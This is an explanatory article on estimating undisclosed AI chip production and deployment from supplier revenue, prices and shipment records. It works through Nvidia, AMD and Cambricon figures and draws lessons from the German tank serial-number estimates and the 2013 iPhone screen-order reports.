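# Estimating undisclosed AI chip production and deployment from supplier and shipment data

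## What is counted and which records exist

An AI chip is a processor package built for training and running artificial-intelligence models; one package counts as one chip, however many pieces of silicon it contains. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. The stock of these chips limits how many large models companies can train and how many people can use those models at once, so governments and researchers want to know its size. Few firms that make or run the chips publish how many they have made or use. Google releases no count of its TPUs. Nvidia, the largest seller, has given a few round totals but no regular figures, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI chip sales.

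Analysts therefore estimate the number from what other parties report: the sales of chip sellers and their suppliers, factory capacity, customs records and customers' spending. To do that, they need to know how a chip is made and which firm handles each step.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design AI chips, but most of them own no chip factory, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips. TSMC etches the circuits onto wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. It then cuts each wafer into dies, the single pieces of silicon that do the computing. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

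SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the most expensive component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers so that it can sit right beside the logic die. They ship the stacks to TSMC, whose CoWoS process joins logic dies and HBM in one package.

Google sets the overall architecture of the TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Google then buys the chips from Broadcom, so TPU sales appear in Broadcom's revenue rather than Google's. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

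A finished package still has to go into a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of them. The servers then go into data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power.

### What the firms publish

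Listed companies must publish accounts, most of them quarterly. These are more useful when a company divides its revenue more finely. Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into computing and networking, and the computing revenue is almost all from AI chips and the servers around them. AMD publishes one data-centre total that combines AI chips with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split for most quarters. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI semiconductors, and its managers have said on investor calls that custom AI chips make up 65–70% of it. Companies can stop providing voluntary details like this.

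Some companies disclose how much of their revenue comes from a single customer. American accounting rules require this when the customer accounts for a tenth or more of revenue, though the company may leave out the name. Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, disclosed that its top customer accounted for 79.1% of its 2024 revenue. Observers widely believe that customer is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which according to separate reports bought about 20,000 Cambricon chips that year. If those chips made up roughly four-fifths of Cambricon's sales, the company sold about 25,000 in total, the same figure Epoch AI derived from its production figures. Buyers sometimes disclose their spending with a supplier. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, and You and colleagues subtract that sum from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to estimate what Google paid.

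Listed companies in Taiwan must publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month, so sales figures for TSMC and Taiwanese server makers come out long before their quarterly accounts. But each monthly figure is a single total, and TSMC's includes smartphone chips as well as AI chips. Customs offices publish the value, and sometimes the quantity, of goods that cross a border, under product codes that cover much more than AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of the institute's work, includes an October 2026 explorer of national shares that draws on such records.

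Records of chip deployment are sparse. Data-centre owners report their total capital spending but seldom say how much of it went on chips. OpenAI, which rents nearly all its hardware, has disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI as the only leading developer to have published such figures over time.

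### Produced, sold, shipped, installed, running

A statement about "how many chips" can refer to any of five quantities:

- **Produced:** packages that have come off the line in working order.
- **Sold:** packages for which the seller has booked revenue.
- **Shipped:** packages delivered to a buyer.
- **Installed:** packages mounted in a powered data centre.
- **Running:** packages doing work at a given moment.

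Cambricon is one of the few companies to publish both units produced and units sold. Its 2025 report gives 127,673 produced and 117,436 sold across all product lines, so about 8% of the year's output stayed in stock. From the report's growth rates, Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon produced 25,042 units and sold 38,943 in 2024. Epoch explains the gap by assuming that the 25,042 units were all data-centre chips and that the other 13,901 sold were small, cheap chips for other devices. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 data-centre chips shipped support this. But if the 2024 production figure covers all product lines, as the 2025 figure does, some of the extra sales must have come from old stock, and the split between the two kinds of chip is less certain.

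Nvidia may book revenue when it sells chips to a middleman, such as a server maker, some time before the data centre's owner receives them. "Shipped" is therefore ambiguous unless the recipient is known.

Installation adds further delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first income from its hardware; by late 2025 the gap had shrunk to weeks. When cumulative sales are growing fast, a delay of months makes the number of chips in operation much smaller than the number sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million of those were in operation at that date, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million.

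Even a chip in a powered rack may be idle or awaiting repair. Accounts and customs records don't show whether a chip is running, so counting running chips requires other evidence.

### One package, two dies

Lithography machines can only print dies up to a certain size, so designers who want a bigger processor put two dies in one package and link them so closely that software can treat them as one. TSMC then makes two dies for each package the buyer receives, and a count of dies is twice the count of packages. Both dies and packages are used as the unit in published figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million GPUs (Nvidia's word for its AI chips) of the Blackwell generation, which Epoch AI reads as 3 million packages. When two estimates differ, it is worth checking first whether they count the same unit.

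### The basic calculation

Most estimates from supplier data come down to one line of arithmetic:

units sold = (part revenue ÷ part price) × the firm's share ÷ parts per unit × yield − additions to inventory

The part can be anything that goes into the chip in a known quantity, such as memory. In an example with invented numbers, a memory maker earns $800 million from HBM in a quarter, at $400 a stack, and an analyst wants to know how many AI chips one of its customers sold.

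- $800 million ÷ $400 = 2 million stacks.
- 60% of them go to the customer: 1.2 million stacks.
- Each chip needs 8 stacks: enough for 150,000 chips.
- 5% are lost in packaging: 142,500 working chips.
- 10,000 go into the customer's own stock: 132,500 sold.

The inputs vary widely in reliability. Revenue is usually the most reliable, since auditors check the annual accounts. Price and share are the least reliable because the parties negotiate them in private, and an error in either changes the estimate by roughly the same proportion. If the stacks had cost $500, the same steps would give 104,000 chips. The number of parts per unit is normally on the product's specification sheet, but an analyst can misread it. If a package has two dies and eight stacks, an analyst who takes the eight to mean stacks per die will get half the right number of chips. Balance sheets report inventory in dollars,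 often including unfinished goods, so it also has to be converted to units.

Timing also causes errors. A memory stack sold in March may go into a chip that leaves the factory in June, so estimating a quarter's chip output from the same quarter's memory sales will overstate output while sales are growing.

When the "part" is the finished chip itself, the share, the parts per unit and the yield all equal one. The inventory correction is also unnecessary because revenue already refers to units sold, so the estimate is revenue divided by price.

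### Ranges instead of single answers

When several inputs are uncertain, a single estimate looks more precise than it is, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose the price in the invented example could be anything from $350 to $450 and the share anything from 50% to 70%, with every value in each range equally likely. A computer draws one price and one share at random, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many thousands of times. Dropping the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results leaves a 90% interval of about 106,000 to 164,000 chips.

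Combining the extreme inputs would give a wider range, 96,000 to 180,000. The simulation gives a narrower range because both inputs are seldom at their extremes together. The narrower range is valid only if the errors in the two inputs are independent. If the price tends to be low when the customer's share is high, the true interval is wider than the simulated one.

A 90% interval of this kind expresses the estimator's belief that the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside it. Drawing more random numbers does not correct a badly chosen input range. For the H100 and the closely related H200, Epoch AI estimated 791,332 units in the third quarter of 2024, with an interval from 675,899 to 930,021. Epoch leaves many figures unrounded because this makes totals slightly more accurate, so the digits do not indicate precision. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its intervals are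 wider, with the top about twice the bottom. The intervals also vary in quality, and Epoch calls its unit-count intervals for Huawei, where it has no revenue model, "relatively unprincipled".

### H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in computing power that the number of chips is a poor measure of total capacity. Epoch AI therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on a chip's specification sheet by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. 8-bit arithmetic uses low-precision numbers, which AI models tolerate well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

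The conversion can change the picture completely, as Epoch AI's median estimates for the last quarter of 2024 show:

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 681,252 | 681,252 |
| Nvidia H20 (downgraded for China) | 325,386 | 48,668 |
| Google TPU v5e | 301,209 | 59,815 |
| Google TPU v6e | 173,436 | 160,903 |

The H20 comes second by units and last by computing power.

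H100-equivalents are a reasonable unit for adding up hardware but a poor measure of how much work it does, because they are based on rated performance and real chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H200 counts the same as an H100, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Leaving out such differences can distort growth estimates as well as totals. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power by the 8-bit measure grew 2.6-fold.

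### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's cumulative total at over 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. Epoch's later methodology gives about 20 million H100-equivalents, over 10 million of them sold in 2025. Much of the increase probably comes from one more quarter of sales, since Epoch puts the total at the end of September 2025 at about 16 million. Epoch also estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025. The two 20 million figures are easy to confuse, and they match only because the average chip in the stock happens to be about as powerful as an H100.

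Epoch AI found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a short report on the finding, gives a 90% interval of six to eight months for the doubling time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a slower rate for the capacity added each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The two results don't contradict each other, because one is for total capacity and the other is for additions to it. The newer result is the better guide to current growth because it excludes the 2023 surge.

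If 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add about 25 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to around 45 million by the end of the year. These figures are extrapolations, not counts, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for one supplier, which is that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs (2 million H100-equivalents) in the third quarter of 2026.

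## Earlier cases: German tanks and iPhones

Estimates of AI chip numbers are hard to check because firms seldom release the true figures, but in two older cases a check later became possible. During the Second World War, American and British analysts estimated German tank output from marks on captured equipment, and German production records became available after the war. In January 2013, newspapers inferred weak iPhone sales from a cut in screen orders, and three months later Apple published the number it had sold.

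### Serial numbers on tanks

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began analysing markings on captured German tyres, and later on tanks, trucks, guns and rockets. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the work and compares its results with the records of the German armaments ministry.

The existing methods were poor. Some analysts projected pre-war output forward, and others worked out how much equipment the known German units would need. Agents and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any figure, and usually settled on one that seemed reasonable. The markings were better evidence because the Germans had put them on the equipment for their own use in tracing defects and managing spare parts.

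Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total N, and an army captures k of them at random. Call the highest captured number m. The total can't be smaller than m and is probably larger. To estimate how much larger, look at the numbers missing from the sample. There are m − k of them below m, and they fall into k gaps: one below the lowest captured number and one between each pair of neighbours. The average gap is therefore (m − k) ÷ k, which equals m/k − 1. If capture is random, the gap above m should on average be as long as the others. Adding it to m gives the estimate:

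N = m + m/k − 1

If the army captures five tanks numbered 23, 61, 88, 140 and 165, then m is 165 and k is 5. The estimate is 165 + 33 − 1 = 197 tanks.

Averaged over many samples, the formula gives the true total. The expected highest number in a sample of k is k(N + 1)/(k + 1), and substituting that for m gives exactly N. An estimate from one small sample can still be far off. If the factory had really made 300 tanks, there would be about a 5% chance that all five captured ones had numbers of 165 or less. With 20 captured tanks, the chance would be about the same if the factory had made only 190.

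This gives a cumulative total. To get a monthly rate, an analyst also needs dates, so that they can estimate the total at two points in time and subtract the earlier from the later.

Real tank numbers had gaps. A central authority gave each producer its own bands of chassis numbers, and each new model started at a new hundred, so the end of the previous hundred often went unused. An analyst who applied the formula directly would have counted tanks that never existed. The embassy's analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers, most of them from captured documents such as log books and repair records. They looked at the last two digits of each number. If the factories had used every number, about a quarter of the sample would have fallen in each quarter of the hundred. For the Mark II tank, 42% fell in the lowest quarter and 10% in the highest. The analysts used imbalances like this to work out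 how much of each hundred the factories had used, and corrected the totals.

Gearboxes were easier to use because each tank type's gearboxes were numbered in one or two unbroken series. The gearbox numbers from one or two new tanks were enough to update an estimate.

Ruggles and Brodie give these figures for monthly tank production:

| Month | Actual output (German records) | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
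|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate of tank production was 39% too high for June 1940, then 10% and 4% too low for the two later dates. The conventional estimates, which combined the views of the American and British agencies, were 4.5 to 8 times the true figures. For tyres, the serial-number estimate was 175,500 a month in early 1943, against an actual average of 186,100 for the year, while other methods had produced estimates of 900,000 to 1.2 million.

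### Road wheels

Just before the Normandy landings in June 1944, army intelligence heard rumours that Germany was building the Mark V tank, the Panther, in large numbers. The analysts had only two Panthers, one of them from the Russians. Two chassis numbers would have been a very weak sample, but each tank had dozens of rubber-tyred road wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould used to make it. Tyre makers numbered their moulds from 1 up.

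The tank captured by the Russians dated from about March 1943, and all its tyres came from one plant. Their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9 and every number appeared at least three times, so the plant almost certainly had nine moulds. The other tank dated from about February 1944, and its tyres came from three companies. For one company, the highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so the analysts estimated that it had about 80 moulds. The serial-number formula uses the same reasoning and, with the 20 or so tyres they had from that company, gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or 79.85.

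The next step was to turn moulds into tanks:

tanks per month = moulds × tyres per mould per month × share not kept for spares ÷ tyres per tank

As an invented example, suppose 150 moulds each make 80 tyres a month, for a total of 12,000. If a fifth go to repairs, 9,600 are left for new tanks. Ruggles and Brodie give a count of 48 tyres for each Panther, so 9,600 tyres are enough for 200 Panthers a month.

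The analysts asked British wheel makers how much one mould could produce. They also used a second method that didn't need this figure. They already had production estimates from serial numbers for three other types of tank, so they calculated the ratio of moulds to tank output for those types and applied it to the Panther. Both methods gave an estimate of about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, and German records later showed 276.

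An error of 2% is smaller than could be expected from this method, which assumed that tank assembly kept pace with the full capacity of the wheel plants and needed a guess about spares. The agreement between the two routes was also weaker support than it looks, because both started from the same count of moulds. But even an error of 30% would not have changed the main conclusion, that Allied troops would meet far more Panthers than their commanders had expected.

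The wheel estimate is closer than the serial number estimate to how analysts count AI chips. They rarely have a random sample of serial numbers, but they can often estimate how many parts one manufacturing step can produce and divide that by the number of parts in each unit.

### Conditions for success

Both estimates depended on the marks running in sequence and on the Germans not falsifying them. After 1940, Germany tried to hide who made what by requiring tank assemblers to replace their names with three-letter codes, but the numbers stayed in order and the codes were easy to break. Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off the old nameplate and stamped the code in its place, and army inspectors kept using the same personal stamps. Tyre makers coded their dates only to keep buyers from learning a tyre's age. Fulda used the letters of FULDA MUNSTER for the twelve months. The method would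 have failed if the Germans had assigned serial numbers at random from a much larger range.

The sample also had to cover everything the factories made. Estimates for assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis) were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943 because the field teams neglected to record them. One collector was reputed to favor Panther tanks. The first report on the V-2 rocket missed about 1,200 of the 1,900 built by then, mostly test models numbered in a separate series.

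For anyone estimating output from parts, the most useful failure is the estimate of V-1 flying bomb production. The bomb's final assembly numbers were too complicated to use, so the analysts relied on the numbers on components such as fuel controls. From these they estimated that Germany made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. Germany probably completed no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly while the component factories carried on. The component count was sound, but the parts were piling up unused, as memory can when AI chip makers lack packaging capacity. The analysts noticed that their estimate was inconsistent with the number of bombs Germany was launching, but they found the explanation only later.

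### Apple's screen orders

On 14 January 2013, the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple had cut its orders for iPhone 5 parts. According to the *Journal*'s report, excerpted in the developer Marco Arment's *Supply-chain error or stock manipulation?* (2013), screen orders for January to March had fallen to roughly half of what Apple had planned because of weak demand. *Nikkei* reported that the original plan was 65 million. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources. Apple's shares fell by about 3%.

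The Register's *Apple 'slashes iPhone 5 screen orders', tight-fisted fanbois blamed* (2013) compared the reduced screen orders with iPhone sales a year earlier. Half of 65 million is 32.5 million screens, or 10.8 million a month, and Apple had sold about 11.7 million iPhones a month a year earlier. The article concluded that sales might be slightly down on the year. It also acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because the year-earlier figure covered every iPhone model, while the screens were for the iPhone 5 alone.

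There was also reason to doubt the starting figure. Mangalindan (2013), in *Did Apple really cut orders for iPhone 5 parts?*, quoted Maynard Um, a Wells Fargo analyst, who thought Apple was very unlikely to have planned to ship 65 million. Shipping that many would have meant exceeding Um's holiday-quarter estimate by 41% in a season when phone sales normally fall. If Apple never planned to ship 65 million, a cut to half that number is weak evidence about demand.

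Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, replied on the company's results call on 23 January. According to the transcript on MacSurfer, he declined to discuss particular rumours but said that a single figure from the supply chain was "not a great proxy for what's going on". He said that Apple bought the same part from several suppliers, and that yields, suppliers' performance and starting inventories all varied. An order cut at one supplier might mean that another had taken over the work, or that fewer screens were failing inspection. Cook had an obvious interest in calming investors, but his reasons were sound.

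Apple (2013) reported in April that it sold 37.4 million iPhones from January to March, up 7% from 35.1 million a year earlier. CRN's *Apple Reports Strong Q2 Results Behind iPhone, iPad Growth* noted that some analysts had forecast a fall.

These figures are Apple's sales, which include phones still on dealers' shelves. StatementDog's *蘋果 (AAPL) 2013 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the April results call, shows that dealers' stocks grew by about 1 million phones during the quarter, so customers bought about 36.4 million. Cook had said in January that customers bought 32.5 million in the same quarter a year earlier (by coincidence, the same number as the halved screen order). Sales to customers therefore grew by about 12%.

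So Cook was right that the reported cut was a poor guide to iPhone sales, which weren't falling. The newspapers had a better case on the general direction. Unit sales grew 7%, down from 88% in the same quarter of the previous year, according to Apple (2012), and Cook conceded in April that Apple's growth had slowed. The sales figures also don't show that the reports of a cut were false, because Apple didn't publish iPhone 5 sales separately or reveal how many screens it had planned to buy.

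Apple stopped publishing unit sales after the quarter that ended in September 2018, so analysts can check later rumours of order cuts only against its revenue and outside estimates.

### Why orders swing more than sales

More generally, orders tend to vary more than final sales, and the swings grow at each step up the supply chain, so a halved order is compatible with steady sales. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analysed this "bullwhip effect" and showed that it can arise even when every firm behaves rationally. They identified four causes: firms base their forecasts on the orders they receive, place their own orders in batches, buy ahead when prices are low, and exaggerate their needs during shortages.

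The effect of forecasting is easy to work through. Suppose a phone maker wants to end each month with screens for two months of sales, and assumes that future sales will match the latest month's. It starts with 200 screens and sells 100 phones a month, so it orders 100 screens. Then sales rise to 110. The maker has 90 screens left and now wants 220, so it orders 130. A 10% rise in sales has become a 30% rise in orders. If the screen maker follows the same rule when it buys glass, the swings are larger still:

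| Month | Phones sold | Screens ordered | Glass panels ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Between the second and third months, phone sales don't change, but glass orders fall by 63%. An analyst who saw only the glass orders would think the phone market had collapsed. Real firms smooth their orders more than this, so the example exaggerates the effect.

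Shortages also lead to double ordering. Suppose the phone maker needs 100 screens a month but its supplier can fill only half of each order. The maker orders 200 to get 100. When the supplier can fill orders in full, the maker goes back to ordering 100, so its orders halve even though it still uses the same number of screens.

This could have happened at Apple. Cook said in January that the iPhone 5 had been in short supply for much of the previous quarter, and buyers have the most reason to over-order during a shortage. But Apple never said whether it had over-ordered, and a real drop in expected demand would have looked the same to outsiders.

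The remedy is to look at several months and several suppliers together. Over a long enough period, a firm can't buy many more screens than it uses, so the swings largely cancel out. In the table, the phone maker sells 420 phones and orders 420 screens over the four months. Glass orders total 380, which is within 10% of phone sales, although no single month after the first is a good guide to sales.

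### Customers' news and suppliers' shares

Links between suppliers and customers can still be informative, and stock market data can be used to test this across many firms. In *Economic Links and Predictable Returns*, Cohen and Frazzini (2008) asked whether news about a company's customers predicts the company's own later stock returns. They used data from 1980 to 2004 and identified the links from companies' disclosures of their major customers, which American accounting rules require.

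Each month they ranked suppliers by how their customers' shares had performed the month before. Buying the top fifth and betting against the bottom fifth would have earned more than 1.5% a month, after adjustment for standard risk factors. If investors had taken in the customers' news at once, the suppliers' shares would have moved at the same time as the customers' and left no such profit.

One example is Coastcast, which made heads for golf clubs and depended on the club maker Callaway for about half its sales. In June 2001, Callaway cut its sales forecast, and its shares fell about 30% in two days. Coastcast's shares barely moved at the time, then fell over the following two months.

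This is good evidence that the links are useful and that investors had neglected them. But Cohen and Frazzini didn't estimate how many products any firm had made, so their results don't test unit counts. They also reasoned from customer to supplier, while an analyst of AI chips more often works from supplier to customer. Finally, their strategy only had to get the direction of share prices right on average across hundreds of companies, while a chip count has to get the quantity right for a single firm.

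## Dividing a chip seller's revenue by its prices

Dividing revenue by price works best for Nvidia, which publishes more detail than its rivals. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales since 2022 has five steps:

1. Start with the computing revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business.
2. Take off software and cloud services.
3. Split the rest between types of chip.
4. Divide each chip's revenue by a range of prices.
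5. Add up the units.

### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its periods don't match calendar years:

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Computing revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
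| February to October 2025 (three quarters) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

The difference between the columns is networking, which covers the switches, cables and other equipment that connect chips. Nvidia gave no explicit split for the first year, so Epoch AI assumed that computing made up 75%. Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in computing revenue in 2024, so step 2 removes only a few per cent.

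Nvidia's data-centre revenue has kept growing. It was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, including $43.0 billion from computing, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion for the quarter to July 2026, and the company then reported $107.6 billion for the quarter to October.

Those last two totals include networking. Computing made up 84% of the October 2025 figure, and at the same share a year later, computing revenue would be about $90 billion. That estimate may be too high, because networking revenue grew 162% in the year to October 2025, while computing revenue grew 56%. If computing's share fell to 80%, its revenue would be $86 billion.

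Nvidia also reports a segment called "Compute & Networking", which was $106 billion in the October 2026 quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. An analyst who mistook it for the computing line would overestimate the number of chips by roughly a fifth. Nvidia now also sells general-purpose processors on their own as well as alongside its AI chips. If that business grows as the company expects, analysts will have to subtract its revenue in step 2 too.

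### Splitting the revenue by chip

The H100, H200 and H20 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Its successor, Blackwell, went on sale in late 2024. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by chip, but its executives' comments on results are enough to reconstruct most of the split. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in the following quarter. Nvidia also sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that following quarter, just before the American government banned their export to China.

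Where Nvidia has disclosed less, Epoch AI relies on indirect evidence. China accounted for 19% of data-centre sales while Nvidia was selling modified A100s and H100s there, so the model assigns those versions about 20% of revenue. It assigns none to the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip with little published sales information. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, and the model treats any such revenue as H100 sales. At about $31,000 per H100, $2.5 billion of L40 sales would make the model overcount H100s by roughly 80,000.

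The split for late 2026 has to include Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin generated nearly $20 billion in revenue in the October quarter. That figure covers the whole Rubin "platform", so an analyst would have to estimate and subtract the portion for networking equipment and other processors before dividing by a chip price.

### Why published prices conflict

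Published H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the price covers. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the eight chips in an H100 server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each. The complete server, which includes networking and other components, cost about $34,000 per chip. Dividing a server's price by eight therefore overstates the price of the chip alone by nearly 40%.

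The model should divide revenue by the computing revenue that Nvidia books per chip, which lies between the price of a bare chip and the per-chip price of a complete server. Nvidia doesn't receive the full server price when a company such as Dell assembles the server, and when Nvidia sells the complete server itself, it books the networking equipment separately. One 2023 article estimated that complete H100 servers made up 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If a server costs 38% more than its bare chips, parts other than the AI chips account for about 28% of its price, and so for less than 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The right figure is therefore much closer to the price of the bare chip.

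Large buyers also get discounts. SemiAnalysis estimated that hyperscalers paid $190,000 for an H100 server by 2025, or under $24,000 per chip, while the public listings that Epoch AI collected were generally around $35,000 per chip. Hyperscalers account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so list prices are a poor estimate of the average price paid.

The most direct evidence is a statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 per chip. Both numbers look rounded, and Epoch AI's revenue breakdown puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which implies an average closer to $30,000. Epoch raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's statement, so his unit total isn't a fully independent check on Epoch's model.

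Blackwell chips raise the same problem on a larger scale, because Nvidia's customers mostly install them in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of B200s, the first widely sold Blackwell chip, cost $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip. HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the time, and subtracting that share would lower SemiAnalysis's figures to $36,000–40,000 per chip.

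After weighing reports like these, Epoch AI settled on the following ranges:

| Chip | Period | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000 | $35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000 | $32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000 | $30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| B200 | From late 2024 | $33,000 | $42,000 |
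| B300 (upgraded B200) | From mid-2025 | $38,000 | $49,000 |

### One quarter worked through

The H20 in the quarter from February to April 2025 is the simplest case, because its revenue is known:

- At $13,000 each, $4.6 billion buys about 354,000 chips.
- At $10,000 each, it buys 460,000.

Dividing revenue by the higher price gives the lower chip count. The higher price is 30% above the lower one, so the higher count is also 30% above the lower count. Epoch AI lists the geometric mean of the two prices, the square root of their product, as a central price. Here it is about $11,400, which gives about 403,000 chips. That is 14% above the lower count, and the higher count is 14% above it.

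An analyst can estimate the rest of the quarter's revenue from rounded inputs. Computing revenue for February to October 2025 was $111.0 billion. Subtracting the October quarter leaves $68 billion for the first two quarters, or about $34 billion each, and removing 3% for software and cloud services leaves $33 billion. Blackwell accounts for 70% of that, or $23.1 billion, and the H20 for $4.6 billion, which leaves $5.3 billion for the H100 and H200.

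| Chip | Revenue | Units at the high price | Units at the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $23.1 billion | 550,000 | 700,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.3 billion | 177,000 | 241,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | 354,000 | 460,000 |
| Total | $33.0 billion | 1,081,000 | 1,401,000 |

A Monte Carlo simulation would give a narrower range for the total if the errors in the three prices were independent, but the errors may well be linked. For example, if Nvidia books more server revenue per chip than the analyst assumed, all three prices are too low and all the counts are too high.

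Mistakes in the revenue split matter most when chip prices differ widely. In this example, the H20 brought in 14% of the revenue but made up about a third of the units. Moving $1 billion of revenue from Blackwell to the H20 would remove about 27,000 B200s from the estimate and add about 88,000 H20s.

### AMD: when the revenue is uncertain too

Because AMD's data-centre revenue combines its Instinct AI chips with its EPYC server processors, You and colleagues have to estimate the AI revenue first. For 2024, they used AMD's statements that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year and that revenue from the MI300 series, its main AI chips at the time, exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter. They filled in the other quarters by assuming that AI chips' share of data-centre revenue rose steadily, from about 30% in the first quarter to 47% in the fourth. The annual total is fairly firm,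 but the quarterly figures are mostly interpolated.

They had no comparable figure for 2025. AMD's data-centre revenue was $3.24 billion in the second quarter. New American export controls had restricted sales of the chip it designed for China, and demand for another new chip, the MI325X, was weak. You and colleagues put the AI share at anywhere from 25% to 40%, or $0.8–1.3 billion. Most of the chips were probably MI300Xs, which they price at $10,000 to $15,000. Using that price range for all of them:

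- $0.8 billion ÷ $15,000 = about 53,000 chips
- $1.3 billion ÷ $10,000 = 130,000 chips

The top of this range is 2.4 times the bottom, compared with 1.3 times for the H20. Even if the price were known exactly, uncertainty about revenue would still make the top 1.6 times the bottom.

A public project sometimes helps analysts estimate a chip's price. AMD supplied about 44,500 MI300A chips for the American supercomputer El Capitan, most of them in the second and third quarters of 2024. You and colleagues derived a price of $6,000–7,500 per chip from the machine's cost and the number of chips, so AMD received roughly $300 million. An analyst who didn't know about the order and divided that revenue by the MI300X's price would have counted only 20,000 to 30,000 chips.

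### Cambricon: when the company publishes units

Cambricon's figure of 117,436 units sold in 2025 makes the chip's price almost unnecessary. But it covers both the Siyuan 590, the company's data-centre AI chip, and its small, cheap "edge" chips. Epoch AI subtracts the edge chips like this:

- Of the 38,943 units sold in 2024, Epoch counts 13,901 as edge chips.
- Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan ($65) per chip.
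- Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At 471 yuan each, that is about 7,204 chips.
- 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

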